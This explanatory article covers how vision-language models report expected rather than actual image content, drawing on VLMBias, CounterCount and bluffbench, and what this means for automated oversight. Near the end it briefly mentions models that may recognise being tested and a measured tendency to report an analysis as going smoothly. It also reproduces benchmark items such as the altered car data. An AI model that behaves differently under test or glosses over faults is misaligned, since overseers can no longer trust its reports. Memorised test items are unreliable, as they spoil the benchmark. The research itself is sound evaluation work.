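# Prior-dominated perception in AI models and its risk for automated scientific oversight

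## What it means for a model to see what it expects

Prior-dominated perception is the tendency of AI models to describe what they expect to see in an image when the image shows something else. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered a well-known table of car data so that plotting it would show fuel efficiency rising with horsepower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plotted the altered data, received the image and described fuel efficiency as falling with horsepower.

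Those were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones do far better. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score on tampered data sets of this kind rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for one released in June 2026. The remaining errors matter most in automated scientific oversight, where people use models to review research, grade evaluations or flag anomalous results, because a checker is most useful when results are unexpected.

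### How a picture becomes words

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common design in which a small component called the projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments of its text. The image tokens and question tokens then form a single sequence. The language model processes this sequence and writes its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step.

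Nothing in this procedure forces the answer to depend on the image. The model computes P(next token | image, text so far). Without the image, it still computes P(next token | text so far), often with high confidence, because developers typically train the language model on an enormous amount of text before they connect an encoder to it. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this text already states that chickens have two legs and that the US flag has 13 stripes.

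A model's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible answers before it uses the image. "Expects" is shorthand for these probabilities and implies nothing about an inner life. The prior comes partly from training and partly from labels and context. In the car experiment, the models wrote the plotting code themselves, so they had the names of the data set and both variables in their input before they had the plot. Researchers can measure a prior by asking the question without the image, as Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) do in *Believing Is Seeing*. One of their images shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. Answering "parrot" is a prior override, in which a model gives the answer its prior supports although the image shows another.

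### Why the best guesser misses every surprise

Some prior override is what good statistical reasoning would produce. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the way to combine an expectation with new evidence:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × evidence ratio

The evidence ratio is the probability of this reading of the image if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the other answer is true.

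Suppose that 95% of plots in some field show the expected trend and 5% show the reverse, so the prior odds are 19 to 1 for the expected trend. Suppose also that a reader working from the image alone is right 90% of the time, whichever trend the plot shows. The reader is then nine times as likely to read a plot as reversed when it is reversed as when it isn't (0.9 divided by 0.1). After a reading of "reversed", the odds still favour the expected trend by 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore answer "expected" every time, even when the image looks reversed.

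Over 1,000 plots, 950 ordinary and 50 reversed, the two policies come out like this:

| Policy | Ordinary plots right | Reversed plots right | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the image reading | 855 | 45 | 90% | 10% |
| Report the likelier answer | 950 | 0 | 95% | 100% |

The miss rate is the share of real errors, violations or anomalies that a checker fails to report. The more accurate reader misses all of them. The less accurate one catches real cases but also raises 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its 140 "reversed" reports are correct, and someone has to look at all of them.

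The result depends on how accurately the reader sees. At 96% accuracy the evidence ratio is 24, which exceeds the prior odds of 19, so the same accuracy-maximising reader starts to follow the image. A clearer picture or a weaker prior should make the reader more likely to follow the image over the expectation.

VLMs do lean in those directions. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four open models a passage and an image that supported different answers, and degraded each in steps. They measured each model's preference with the passage alone, with the image alone and with neither. They then predicted its preference with both by adding these measurements, with a fitted weight for each source (in logarithms, the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition). The predictions accounted for 80 to 86%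 of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth, Gemma 3. A version that gave the passage and image the full weight Bayes' rule prescribes did clearly worse, and Barua and colleagues do not claim that the models reason optimally.

Vankadaru and DuTell tested the effects of image clarity and prior strength in eleven open models, varying the evidence but not altering the models' own priors. Both factors had the predicted effect in ten of the models, with no detectable interaction between them. The clarity effect also appeared in three 2026 models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In the open models, however, the two factors together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation on held-out conflicts. Bayes' rule therefore predicts the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to whether a model will misreport a particular picture.

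### Reporting an image and reporting a belief

Average accuracy hides this failure. Any test that samples plots as they occur in the field will rank the 95% reader above the 90% reader, and the useless policy will score higher as surprises become rarer. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a decade of work on visual question answering, arguing that an overall score obscures where the failure lies, so a test has to separate perception from inference.

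An overseer also needs reports that carry evidence about the image, even if a reader who ignores the image would be right more often. A reader who answers "expected" every time provides no information about the plot, so the answer has an evidence ratio of 1. The 90% reader's report has a ratio of 9, and the ratios of independent reports multiply. If two readers with independent errors both report a reversed trend, the combined ratio is 81, which moves the odds to about 4 to 1 in favour of a real surprise. A hundred readers who report their beliefs, and so always answer "expected", would never produce those odds, and neither would a hundred copies of one model, whose errors are unlikely to be independent. The overseer can apply a prior to a plain report of the image, but cannot remove the prior from a report that already includes it.

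*Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a way of scoring. One of its charts draws planets as bubbles sized by diameter, with Mars and Jupiter swapped. A model that answers "Jupiter" when asked which has the larger diameter is factually correct but visually incorrect. On an accurate chart, the same answer would be correct in both senses, and the model could have reached it by reading the chart or by remembering the solar system. Thirty people answered 48 questions about falsified charts, and all of them followed the charts overall. Of 15 models, nine leaned towards the chart and six towards the remembered fact, though several of the margins were too small to be sure of.

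In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) rightly argue that an analyst cannot work without labels, because context often shows that a result is strange or a data file is corrupt. A human analyst who saw fuel efficiency rising with horsepower, for example, would suspect the data before revising any views about engines. But someone has to report the upward trend before anyone can suspect the data.

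### Three causes of a wrong report

A model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. A resolution failure occurs when the model's vision does not pick up a detail, regardless of what the model expected. For example, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, over 3,000 in all, so a thin line or a single stray data point may leave little trace in it. Resolution failures seem to be more common than prior override on scientific images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) sorted the wrong answers of 28 models and attributed a median of 33.4% to limited visual precision and 21.5% to prior override, though sorting answers cannot establish what the encoder had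 picked up.

In other cases, the encoder captures the detail, but the model still gives the familiar answer a higher probability. Vo and colleagues report a hint of this. A simple classifier could recover leg counts from the encoder's output with 95% accuracy, while the models' own counts were nearly always wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) observes that most proposed remedies, such as cropping, zooming and better encoders, assume that the model cannot yet use the relevant visual evidence. A sharper image may not help if the model already has that evidence but the familiar answer overrides it.

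A model may also leave out something it could have reported, because the task did not ask for it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and told four models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o, by then an old model, never mentioned the star. When told instead to describe everything, including anything unexpected, it mentioned the star in nearly every image. Shin counts an omission only where the same model reported the object under the open instruction. This shows that the model could detect the object, but not that it registered the object while counting ribs. Without such a check, a model that says nothing about an object may have failed to perceive it or may have perceived it and not mentioned it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) notes this ambiguity in its own results, and says that resolving it requires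 separately asking the model to identify the mark.

### How a counterfactual test works

To detect prior override, experimenters need images that contradict what the model expects. A counterfactual image is one altered so that the correct answer differs from the familiar one, such as a picture of a dog with a fifth leg. The question is neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Vo and colleagues note that many earlier tests put a false statement in the question. A wrong answer on those tests might have come from the wording. The main measure is the bias rate, the share of answers on counterfactual images that match the familiar, wrong answer. A model that answers "six" for the five-legged dog is also wrong, but not because it followed its prior, so *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) counts prior-following errors separately from other wrong responses.

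The usual control repeats the question on the unaltered image. In the test by Vo and colleagues, five models from 2025 scored 100% on that control but averaged 17% on the altered versions, where about three-quarters of their answers matched the familiar one. The control establishes that the models recognised the subject and had the familiar answer available, but not that they could count. A model that ignored the image and answered from its training on dogs would also score 100%.

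So a good test needs a further control that removes the expectation but keeps the visual task. For plots, the experimenter can simply replace the real names with neutral ones. Altman and Couch found that three models correctly described plots with labels such as "x" and "y" 85 to 100% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried neutral labels on their falsified charts, and added a version with no chart. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, picked the charted answer 72% of the time under neutral labels and 33% under the real names. With no chart, it gave the real-world answer 85% of the time, which shows it had a prior to follow. So the model could read most of the charts, but restoring the real names cut its use of them by more than half. A photograph of a dog has no label to remove, so a high bias rate on animal legs is weaker evidence of override, because a model that cannot make out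 the fifth leg will also answer "four".

### What depends on it

Studies have measured models misreading charts and miscounting legs, but harm to oversight is so far only an inference from those results. In research review, a model that reads a paper's text before checking its figures may think each figure shows the trend that the text describes. In safety evaluation, a model judge (a model that grades another system's output or behaviour) may overlook a violation because the rest of the record looks like ordinary good conduct. When the task is to detect surprising results, an agent that runs experiments and reads its own plots may record the textbook trend and leave no sign in its summary that there was anything to check.

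## Experiments with altered photographs, logos and game boards

Earlier benchmarks for prior override often mentioned the disputed detail in the question. HallusionBench (2024) has 181 hand-collected images, and VLind-Bench (2025) has 2,576 images from an image generator. Both use yes-or-no questions such as "Does the car have square wheels?" ViLP (2025) has 600 images, and some of its questions include a misleading fact. Vo and colleagues, who compared the three, note that even some of ViLP's plainer questions name a famous subject, such as Red Square in a question about which city it is in, so the wording could still cause an error.

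### The VLMBias test

Vo and colleagues presented the VLMBias test at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They changed one feature of a familiar subject and asked models to count it, wording each question in two ways, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The questions are neutral and avoid brand names, so Nike's swooshes become "stylized curves". The set has 464 pictures in seven domains, with each picture at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. The table shows the average results of five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

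| Domain | What the pictures show | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 23 birds with a third leg, 68 mammals with a fifth | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | Shoe and car logos with extra stripes, curves, circles, points or prongs | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many or too few | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | Starting positions in chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) with one piece missing or swapped | 26.25% | 67.92% |
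| Game boards | Chess, xiangqi, Sudoku or Go boards with one row or column too many or too few | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Classic illusions, and versions that reverse the correct answer | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern of the others | 22.44% | 43.45% |

All five models were perfect on the 66 unaltered control pictures. On the VLMBias images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, ranging from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini, and their bias rate was 75.70%. Repeating the questions didn't help much. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times each, on average 93% of a model's answers to a question were the same. The two models reported an average confidence of 91% but were right 18% of the time.

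The 17.05% average slightly overstates how well the models did. Half of the illusion images are unaltered originals, and the illusion questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50% on them. The average over the other six domains is 11.4%.

The illusions show how little a model's answer can reveal about a picture. In the original Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the altered version, they really are unequal. Across all six illusions, the models gave the textbook answer ("equal" for Ebbinghaus) on 78% of the originals, where it was right, and on about 76% of the altered versions, where it was wrong. The evidence ratio of that answer is therefore close to 1. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the exception, giving the textbook answer less than half the time.

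### A prior from inside the picture

The patterned grids test an expectation that no model could have learned in training, because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns. Each grid has between 6 and 12 cells on a side, and the number of dots or tally marks in a cell grows steadily from one at the edge to a maximum at the centre. A single cell breaks this rule, for example by lacking a dot, and the question is about that cell. Only the neighbouring cells suggest what it should contain.

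The models gave the number that fitted the pattern 43.45% of the time and the correct number 22.44% of the time. This bias is much weaker than the one for animals, and 44% of the wrong answers did not follow the pattern at all, so miscounting must account for part of the failure. Vo and colleagues also left the grids out of their control test on unaltered pictures, so there is no score for cells that follow the pattern. Still, the result suggests that a model with no prior expectation about the subject can misreport an outlier because the rest of the image is regular, as tables and plots often are.

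### What moves the answers

If expectation causes these errors, strengthening it should produce more of them. Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name (such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion") above each picture, and accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. Putting the name in the question lowered the average accuracy of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 18.42% to 13.67%. More than half of that drop came from chess pieces, where o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44% to 16%. Accuracy at counting legs stayed near zero with or without the name.

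*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026), a later test of the same kind, used mostly photo-like images and found that it made almost no difference whether the question used the word "parrot" or "animal". A recognisable picture seems to create the expectation by itself, while a name can add to it when the picture is more abstract.

Weakening the expectation had a larger effect. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, for example by cutting the animal or logo out of its scene, accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points, from 75.70% to 35.12%. Accuracy rose less than the bias rate fell because wrong answers other than the familiar one rose from about 7% to about 27% of the total. So in roughly half of the cases where a model stopped giving the familiar answer, it gave a different wrong answer.

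The same thing happened, more starkly, when Vo and colleagues showed models example images before asking about the animals. Seeing one normal and one five-legged animal, both labelled, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 9.52% to 25.27%, but o4-mini's only from 0.18% to 1.84%. o4-mini sometimes questioned whether the labels were right. Stronger labels and an explicit hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 60.81%. The same help cut o4-mini's bias rate (how often it answered "four") from 97.25% to 13.04%, but it still counted the legs correctly only 8.30% of the time.

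*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reran parts of VLMBias with reworded prompts. One rewording cut GPT-4.1's bias rate on game boards from 97.6% to 86.3%, but the model's accuracy stayed at zero.

Simply asking the models to be careful improved accuracy only slightly. Telling them to use only what was visible added 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.70. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on animals from 2.12% to 2.80%.

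Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for every original picture but for only 25.11% of the altered ones, where random guessing would score 50%. When shown the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs, the models correctly said "no" 11.76% of the time. Both figures probably overstate the bias, because the correct answer for an altered picture was always "no" and VLMs generally tend to say "yes". Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their own test because of this tendency. Some of the questions are also debatable, since a person might well agree that a flag with one star missing is still the flag of that country.

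### Reasoning, tools and size

In models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then declined. The bias rate kept falling as the reasoning grew longer. The experiment did not control the length of the reasoning, so the models may have reasoned longest about the questions they found hardest, which would produce a decline in accuracy even if longer reasoning did no harm. o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

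Vo and colleagues also ran o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could write code to crop and enlarge the image. It used these tools on only 29.66% of the questions. On the largest images, its overall accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. It was right on 51.59% of the questions where it used the tools, but it chose when to use them, so this doesn't prove that they would help on every question. On animals, it used tools more often than average but was right in only 8.33% of the cases where it used them.

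Models trained to point at objects did much better at counting legs. Moondream-2B, a small open model whose counting function lists the coordinates of each item it finds, scored 74.36% on the animals. Molmo-72B, a larger open model, scored 90.11% when it used pointing. These results suggest that the extra leg is clear enough for even a very small VLM to find. But Moondream-2B scored only 1.79% on game boards and 0% on the patterned grids.

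In *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original failures on three open models, using the animals and the flags with stars. Asking for the position of every star raised accuracy on flags to as much as 40%, but the models still struggled to count the animals' legs.

In VLMBias, larger open models did no better than small ones and followed their priors more. The bias rate was 52.56% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 67.94% for the 72-billion version. For Pixtral, it was 58.96% at 12 billion parameters and 72.31% at 124 billion. Vo and colleagues suggest that the more knowledge a model has, the more that knowledge can bias it. This explanation looks doubtful as a general rule, because larger models were more accurate and less biased in all the newer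 open families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested except Gemma 3.

### How people compare

The human baseline covers only the animals. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people ten pictures each, half of them altered, for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. On the altered animals, people were right 50% of the time after 0.2 seconds and 93.75% after 2 seconds. The familiar number made up 34% of the answers at the shortest exposure and 5% at 2 seconds, so people given little time make the same mistake. The paper's conclusion gives the human accuracy range as about 45% to 96%, slightly wider than its detailed results.

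These results show that the altered animals are easy to read, but they may not extend to a Go board with 20 lines or a small emblem on a car, which would also take a person more time.

### Scores of newer models

VLMBias scores have risen a great deal, but very unevenly. Of the two later models from 2025 that Vo and colleagues added, Grok 4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on legs.

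The best score so far comes from ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, the release page for a model family from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The page gives these results, in per cent. CountBench tests ordinary object counting.

| Model | VLMBias | CountBench | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 28.0 | 91.2 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 | 69.9 |
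| Seed1.8 | 62.0 | 96.3 | 63.9 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 | 68.0 |

Seed2.0 Pro is the only model in this table from 2026. ByteDance Seed labels it 0215 on a later version of the page, apparently for 15 February. These models score nearly the same on the other two tests, but their VLMBias scores range from 21 to 77, so better general counting alone does not explain ByteDance's and Google's improvements.

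These numbers warrant some caution because ByteDance was comparing its own models with its competitors' and took the Gemini score from a technical report. Protocols also seem to differ between sources, since ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3%, while Vo and colleagues measured 16.02%. ByteDance published accuracy without bias rates, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors are due to prior override.

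Gemini 3 Pro got all nine drawings right in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025), but this perfect score means less than it seems to. The same model scored about 51% on the actual benchmark, and Batra's drawings were simple ones he made himself, four of them meant to test bias. One drawing was a cat with six well-separated lines for legs and the words "Count carefully!" underneath. Another was a plain shoe with two stripes and no sign of a brand, which gives a model little reason to expect three.

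CounterCount is the closest successor to VLMBias with results for mid-2026 models. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of images, each showing a normal and an altered version of the same subject. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored highest on the normal images (96.9%) but got 47.5% on the altered ones, behind the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%).

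Alzahrani and colleagues measured these scores with reasoning switched off. Turning it on in four open models added 3.8 points on average, but they did not try it on the study's two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. No one seems to have rerun all of VLMBias, including the bias rates and follow-up tests, on any leading model from the second half of 2026.

### Are the models just bad at counting?

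VLMs do miscount, and VLMBias alone cannot fully separate this from prior override. The high bias rates point to override, but nearly every alteration in VLMBias changes the count by one, so a model that miscounts by one will often give the familiar number by accident. A model that tends to miss items will tend to give the familiar number when the alteration added an item.

Some of the domains are also difficult apart from any effect of priors. Vo and colleagues report that o4-mini could count four stripes on an Adidas-style logo against a white background, so they placed the logos on shoes and cars to make the task harder. The models then scored 17.57% on shoes and 0.44% on cars, where the emblem is much smaller. Difficulty resolving small details could explain much of that gap. However, enlarging the whole image from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%.

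One of the paper's side experiments keeps the count the same but replaces the familiar subject with plain rectangles. LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, had to tell four items from five. It counted poorly even with the rectangles, at 65.52% accuracy, and did no better than chance with animal legs, at 49.71%.

CounterCount answers the objection more fully. Most of its counts are small, and many of its changes are large, such as a giraffe with five heads. Even so, 77% of the errors on altered images gave the familiar number. The questions were multiple choice with three wrong options, so random errors would have given the familiar number about a third of the time. When the questions were open-ended, the familiar number still made up about 74% of the errors.

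The direction of the change also mattered, with a bias rate of 64 to 67% when a part was missing and 22 to 36% when there were extra parts. Simple oversight doesn't explain this pattern, because it would cause the most errors with added parts, and a model that reports four legs on a three-legged animal has not overlooked a leg. *Seeing What Is Actually There* supports the same conclusion, reporting that GPT-5 gave the familiar count on 84.5% of the altered counting images.

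Models still have difficulty counting, however. Accuracy on CounterCount's altered images fell from 69% for a count of two to 20% for seven or more. Models scored 78% on its flags, which had changes such as a second red circle on the flag of Japan. They scored 9.25% on the flags in VLMBias, which have at least three stars or five stripes. CounterCount tested newer models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the lowest VLMBias scores result both from prior override and from tasks that the models could not have done well anyway.

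### Artificial and rare pictures

Image generators made the animals and logos in VLMBias, so the tested models may have been reacting to flaws in the pictures. The evidence for this is weak. Code drew the images in the other five domains, and results on the code-drawn game boards were almost the same as on the animals. People had no trouble with the generated animals, and Vo and colleagues checked every generated picture by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias rate of 100% even on animals drawn by another Gemini model.

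The image generators have a similar bias. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. CounterCount does not rule out this problem, because its images also come from a generator. Its human score of 97.5% is reassuring, but it somewhat overstates individual accuracy because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a screening test.

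A stronger objection is that such pictures are rare, which no control can change. The scores measure how often models err when a picture contradicts expectation, not how often that happens in ordinary use. Models also have exceptionally strong priors about legs and logos, so the 94% bias rate on animals should not be assumed to apply to other tasks, such as reading the trend in an unfamiliar data set.

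Rarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because models still make many errors when warned to expect unusual pictures. When Alzahrani and colleagues told their models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw, average accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

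## Experiments with plots whose data contradict expectation

Experimenters can weaken a model's expectation about a plot just by changing the labels, which they can't do with a photograph. The longest series of such tests is bluffbench, the benchmark that includes the altered car data. Couch and Altman built it at Posit, a company that makes software for data scientists, after models in Posit's data-analysis agents described trends that were not in the plots.

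### Familiar, invented and unlabelled data

As in the car example, the model describes plots it has drawn itself. Its only tool draws plots, so it can't easily check its reading by calculating a correlation.

Eleven of the questions use well-known data sets that the experimenters secretly altered. In the car data, they replaced each car's horsepower with the table's highest horsepower minus the car's own. This reverses the direction of any correlation with horsepower but leaves its strength unchanged. In another question, large diamonds cost less than small ones.

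Thirteen more questions use invented data, with data set and variable names that suggest a relationship the numbers contradict. In a control condition, the names are neutral, such as "df", "x" and "y", and models must describe rising, falling and curved patterns that the names don't suggest. Couch and Altman ran the altered and invented questions three times on each model, so each model's score is based on 33 answers for the altered data sets and 39 for the invented ones.

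One invented table lists the weekly study hours and exam scores of 75 students. These are its first ten rows, sorted by hours and rounded:

| Weekly study hours | Exam scores |
|---|---|
| 8.1, 8.3, 14.8 | 60.1, 62.1, 58.8 |
| 20.2, 23.9, 24.4 | 85.6, 89.7, 92.9 |
| 28.4, 29.1, 32.1, 34.2 | 64.3, 60.6, 63.9, 61.7 |

In this table, scores stay near 60 except among students who studied 20 to 25 hours, who scored almost 30 points higher. Most people would expect scores to rise with study time, but across the whole table the two are essentially uncorrelated. An analyst would want to find out whether the jump is an error in the data or has a real cause, such as a special study programme those students attended.

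In the answers that Couch and Altman quote, GPT-5 described the high-scoring cluster, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that these students did better than those who studied even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also described the cluster but added that more study time went with slightly better scores on average. An answer can therefore include both the surprising observation and the expected trend, and someone who reads only its summary sentence may miss the surprise.

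According to Posit, these three models scored below 10% on the altered data sets, 50 to 65% on the invented data and 67 to 85% on the neutral plots in November 2025. One would predict this order if expectation caused the errors, because the car data probably appeared many times in the models' training data and the invented student data never did. The comparison is loose, though, because the patterns differ as well as the names, and a sudden jump may be easier to notice than a reversed slope. The models also made errors on the neutral plots, so some errors had nothing to do with expectation.

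### A correct description that the model rejected

In January 2026, Altman and Couch tested whether the models could see the patterns at all. On neutral plots, GPT-5.2 scored 100%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85%. When the models received only the image and did not write the code, the scores were 97%, 100% and 87%. Poor image quality was therefore an unlikely cause of the failures. Yet none of the three reported that the altered diamonds became cheaper as they got larger.

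One test used two copies of the same model. The first copy, which had no access to the conversation, received the plot and instructions to ignore the axis labels and describe only the visual pattern. The main copy then received this description as text and wrote the final answer. In the diamond example, the first copy correctly described a falling trend, but the main copy still reported a rising one. Altman and Couch found the first copy's descriptions relatively accurate in general, though they give no score, and found that the main copy usually treated them as doubtful or ignored them.

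This is better evidence of prior override than a low score alone. The two copies had the same vision, and one of them could read the plot. The main copy received words instead of an image, so its mistake cannot have been visual. There was some reason for doubt, because large diamonds do cost more, but the main copy reported the usual trend as if the plot showed it, which hid the discrepancy.

### Fixes that worked only against weaker expectations

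Altman and Couch tried this arrangement as one of several fixes for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Fix | What the model did | Altered known data | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | Described the visual elements in a note, as if it knew nothing of the subject, then answered | No improvement | Rose to 92% |
| Extended thinking | Wrote the memo and also had 2,000 tokens for reasoning | No improvement | Some improvement |
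| Intermediary model | Received another copy's description of the plot | No improvement | Little improvement |

None of these raised accuracy on the altered data sets above about 10%. The memo's success on the invented data matters more for everyday analysis, where people rarely alter well-known data sets. It also fits the idea that a description written before the interpretation can overcome a moderate expectation but not a very strong one.

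As a fourth fix, Altman and Couch used a feature of Claude models that lets a developer write the beginning of the model's answer. They inserted the intermediary's description there, so the model had to continue from it. Scores rose, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text, which the model often went on to contradict.

### The rise from 9% to 73%

Newer models did much better without any of these fixes. Posit published the following record scores on the altered data sets in June 2026. Each date is the model's release date.

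| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 33, from 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 24 for Fable 5. (Sonnet 4.5 scored below 10% in the original results, so its 12% probably comes from a rerun with an extra correct answer or two.) With so few answers, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 3 to 24% for a score of 9%, and 56 to 85% for a score of 73%. The improvement over the whole period is therefore real, but Fable 5's lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is only two answers. The actual uncertainty is larger than these intervals because three attempts at the same data set are not independent.

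Fable 5's score probably understates what it can do. Almost all of its failures were on questions that triggered a biology safety filter, which automatically passes requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. All the recent models that Posit charted scored high on the invented and neutral data.

Such fast change is common in research on language models. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. The original bluffbench result weakened in about seven months.

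Some of the rise could come from familiarity with the test. Posit warns that newer models may have been trained on bluffbench and Posit's articles about it, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. A model that has read about the altered car data has a new expectation that a plot of horsepower against fuel efficiency may be a trick. It could then give the right answer more often without being any better at reporting surprises elsewhere.

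The conversations are also unusually simple. By default they include no background instructions, and the request for a plot comes in the first message. A working agent may have tens of thousands of tokens of instructions and draw its plots hundreds of turns into a session.

### Subtle faults in realistic sessions

In July 2026, Posit released bluffbench2, which imitates ordinary data analysis. The model works as a coding agent that can run code in the statistical programming language R. It first handles a few routine requests, such as loading a file or making a table, while receiving automatic reminders like those in real agent software. The user then asks for a plot, which contains a subtle fault.

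One plot of patients' cholesterol looks normal except that a few points lie exactly on a straight line. Someone at one study site had filled in missing measurements with values calculated from a fitted line, and an analyst who noticed this would remove those values. Other plots show the effects of a stuck sensor, swapped columns, mixed units, a faulty merge of two tables, or repeated measurements that look independent.

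A model earns a full point if it mentions the fault in its first reply. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the model earns half a point if it mentions the fault then. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16% each. If all their credit came from half points, they mentioned at most 32% of the faults, so they missed at least two-thirds of them even when the user asked directly what they saw in the plot.

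Posit attributes these misses mainly to limited vision. When its developers made the faults slightly more obvious, models usually reported them. For example, Opus 4.8 consistently noticed a somewhat denser cluster of points in an earlier version of one plot. If Posit is right, most of the misses were resolution failures. The scoring also supports this explanation, since a model that noticed a fault but didn't think it worth mentioning could have earned half a point when asked.

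The evidence is not conclusive, however. A clearer fault is stronger evidence against the expectation that the data are sound, so a model that combines evidence with a prior would also report clear faults and miss faint ones. The follow-up question comes after the model has described the plot, which may lead it to repeat its first description. Showing the same plots with neutral labels to a fresh copy of the model, as in the January tests, would help distinguish the two explanations. Posit says the benchmark also measures a tendency to act as though an analysis is going smoothly.

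Some models added unrequested fitted lines and confidence bands to their plots, which seemed to make them substantially less likely to notice the fault. The models chose when to add lines, so the plots with lines may have been harder to begin with. But the effect is plausible, because a straight line draws attention to the overall trend and, in a case like the cholesterol plot, could run directly over the suspicious points.

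### Does the old trick survive in a long session?

Posit's statements from June and July seem to conflict. In June, Posit wrote that even the best models still struggled to notice counterintuitive patterns in long, messy sessions. In July, it reported that its developers had begun bluffbench2 by placing the original kind of trick in longer, more realistic sessions. They were surprised to find that the models generally no longer fell for it.

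The two statements are compatible if the June remark referred mainly to subtle faults. Posit mentioned "subtle artifacts" in the same article, and said it had measured the problem with tests it would soon release. On this reading, current models usually notice when a whole trend runs the wrong way, even late in a session, but miss a handful of odd points. The July account deserves more weight on the old trick because it describes a specific attempt that failed. But neither article gives a score for that attempt, so it is unclear how often the trick still worked.

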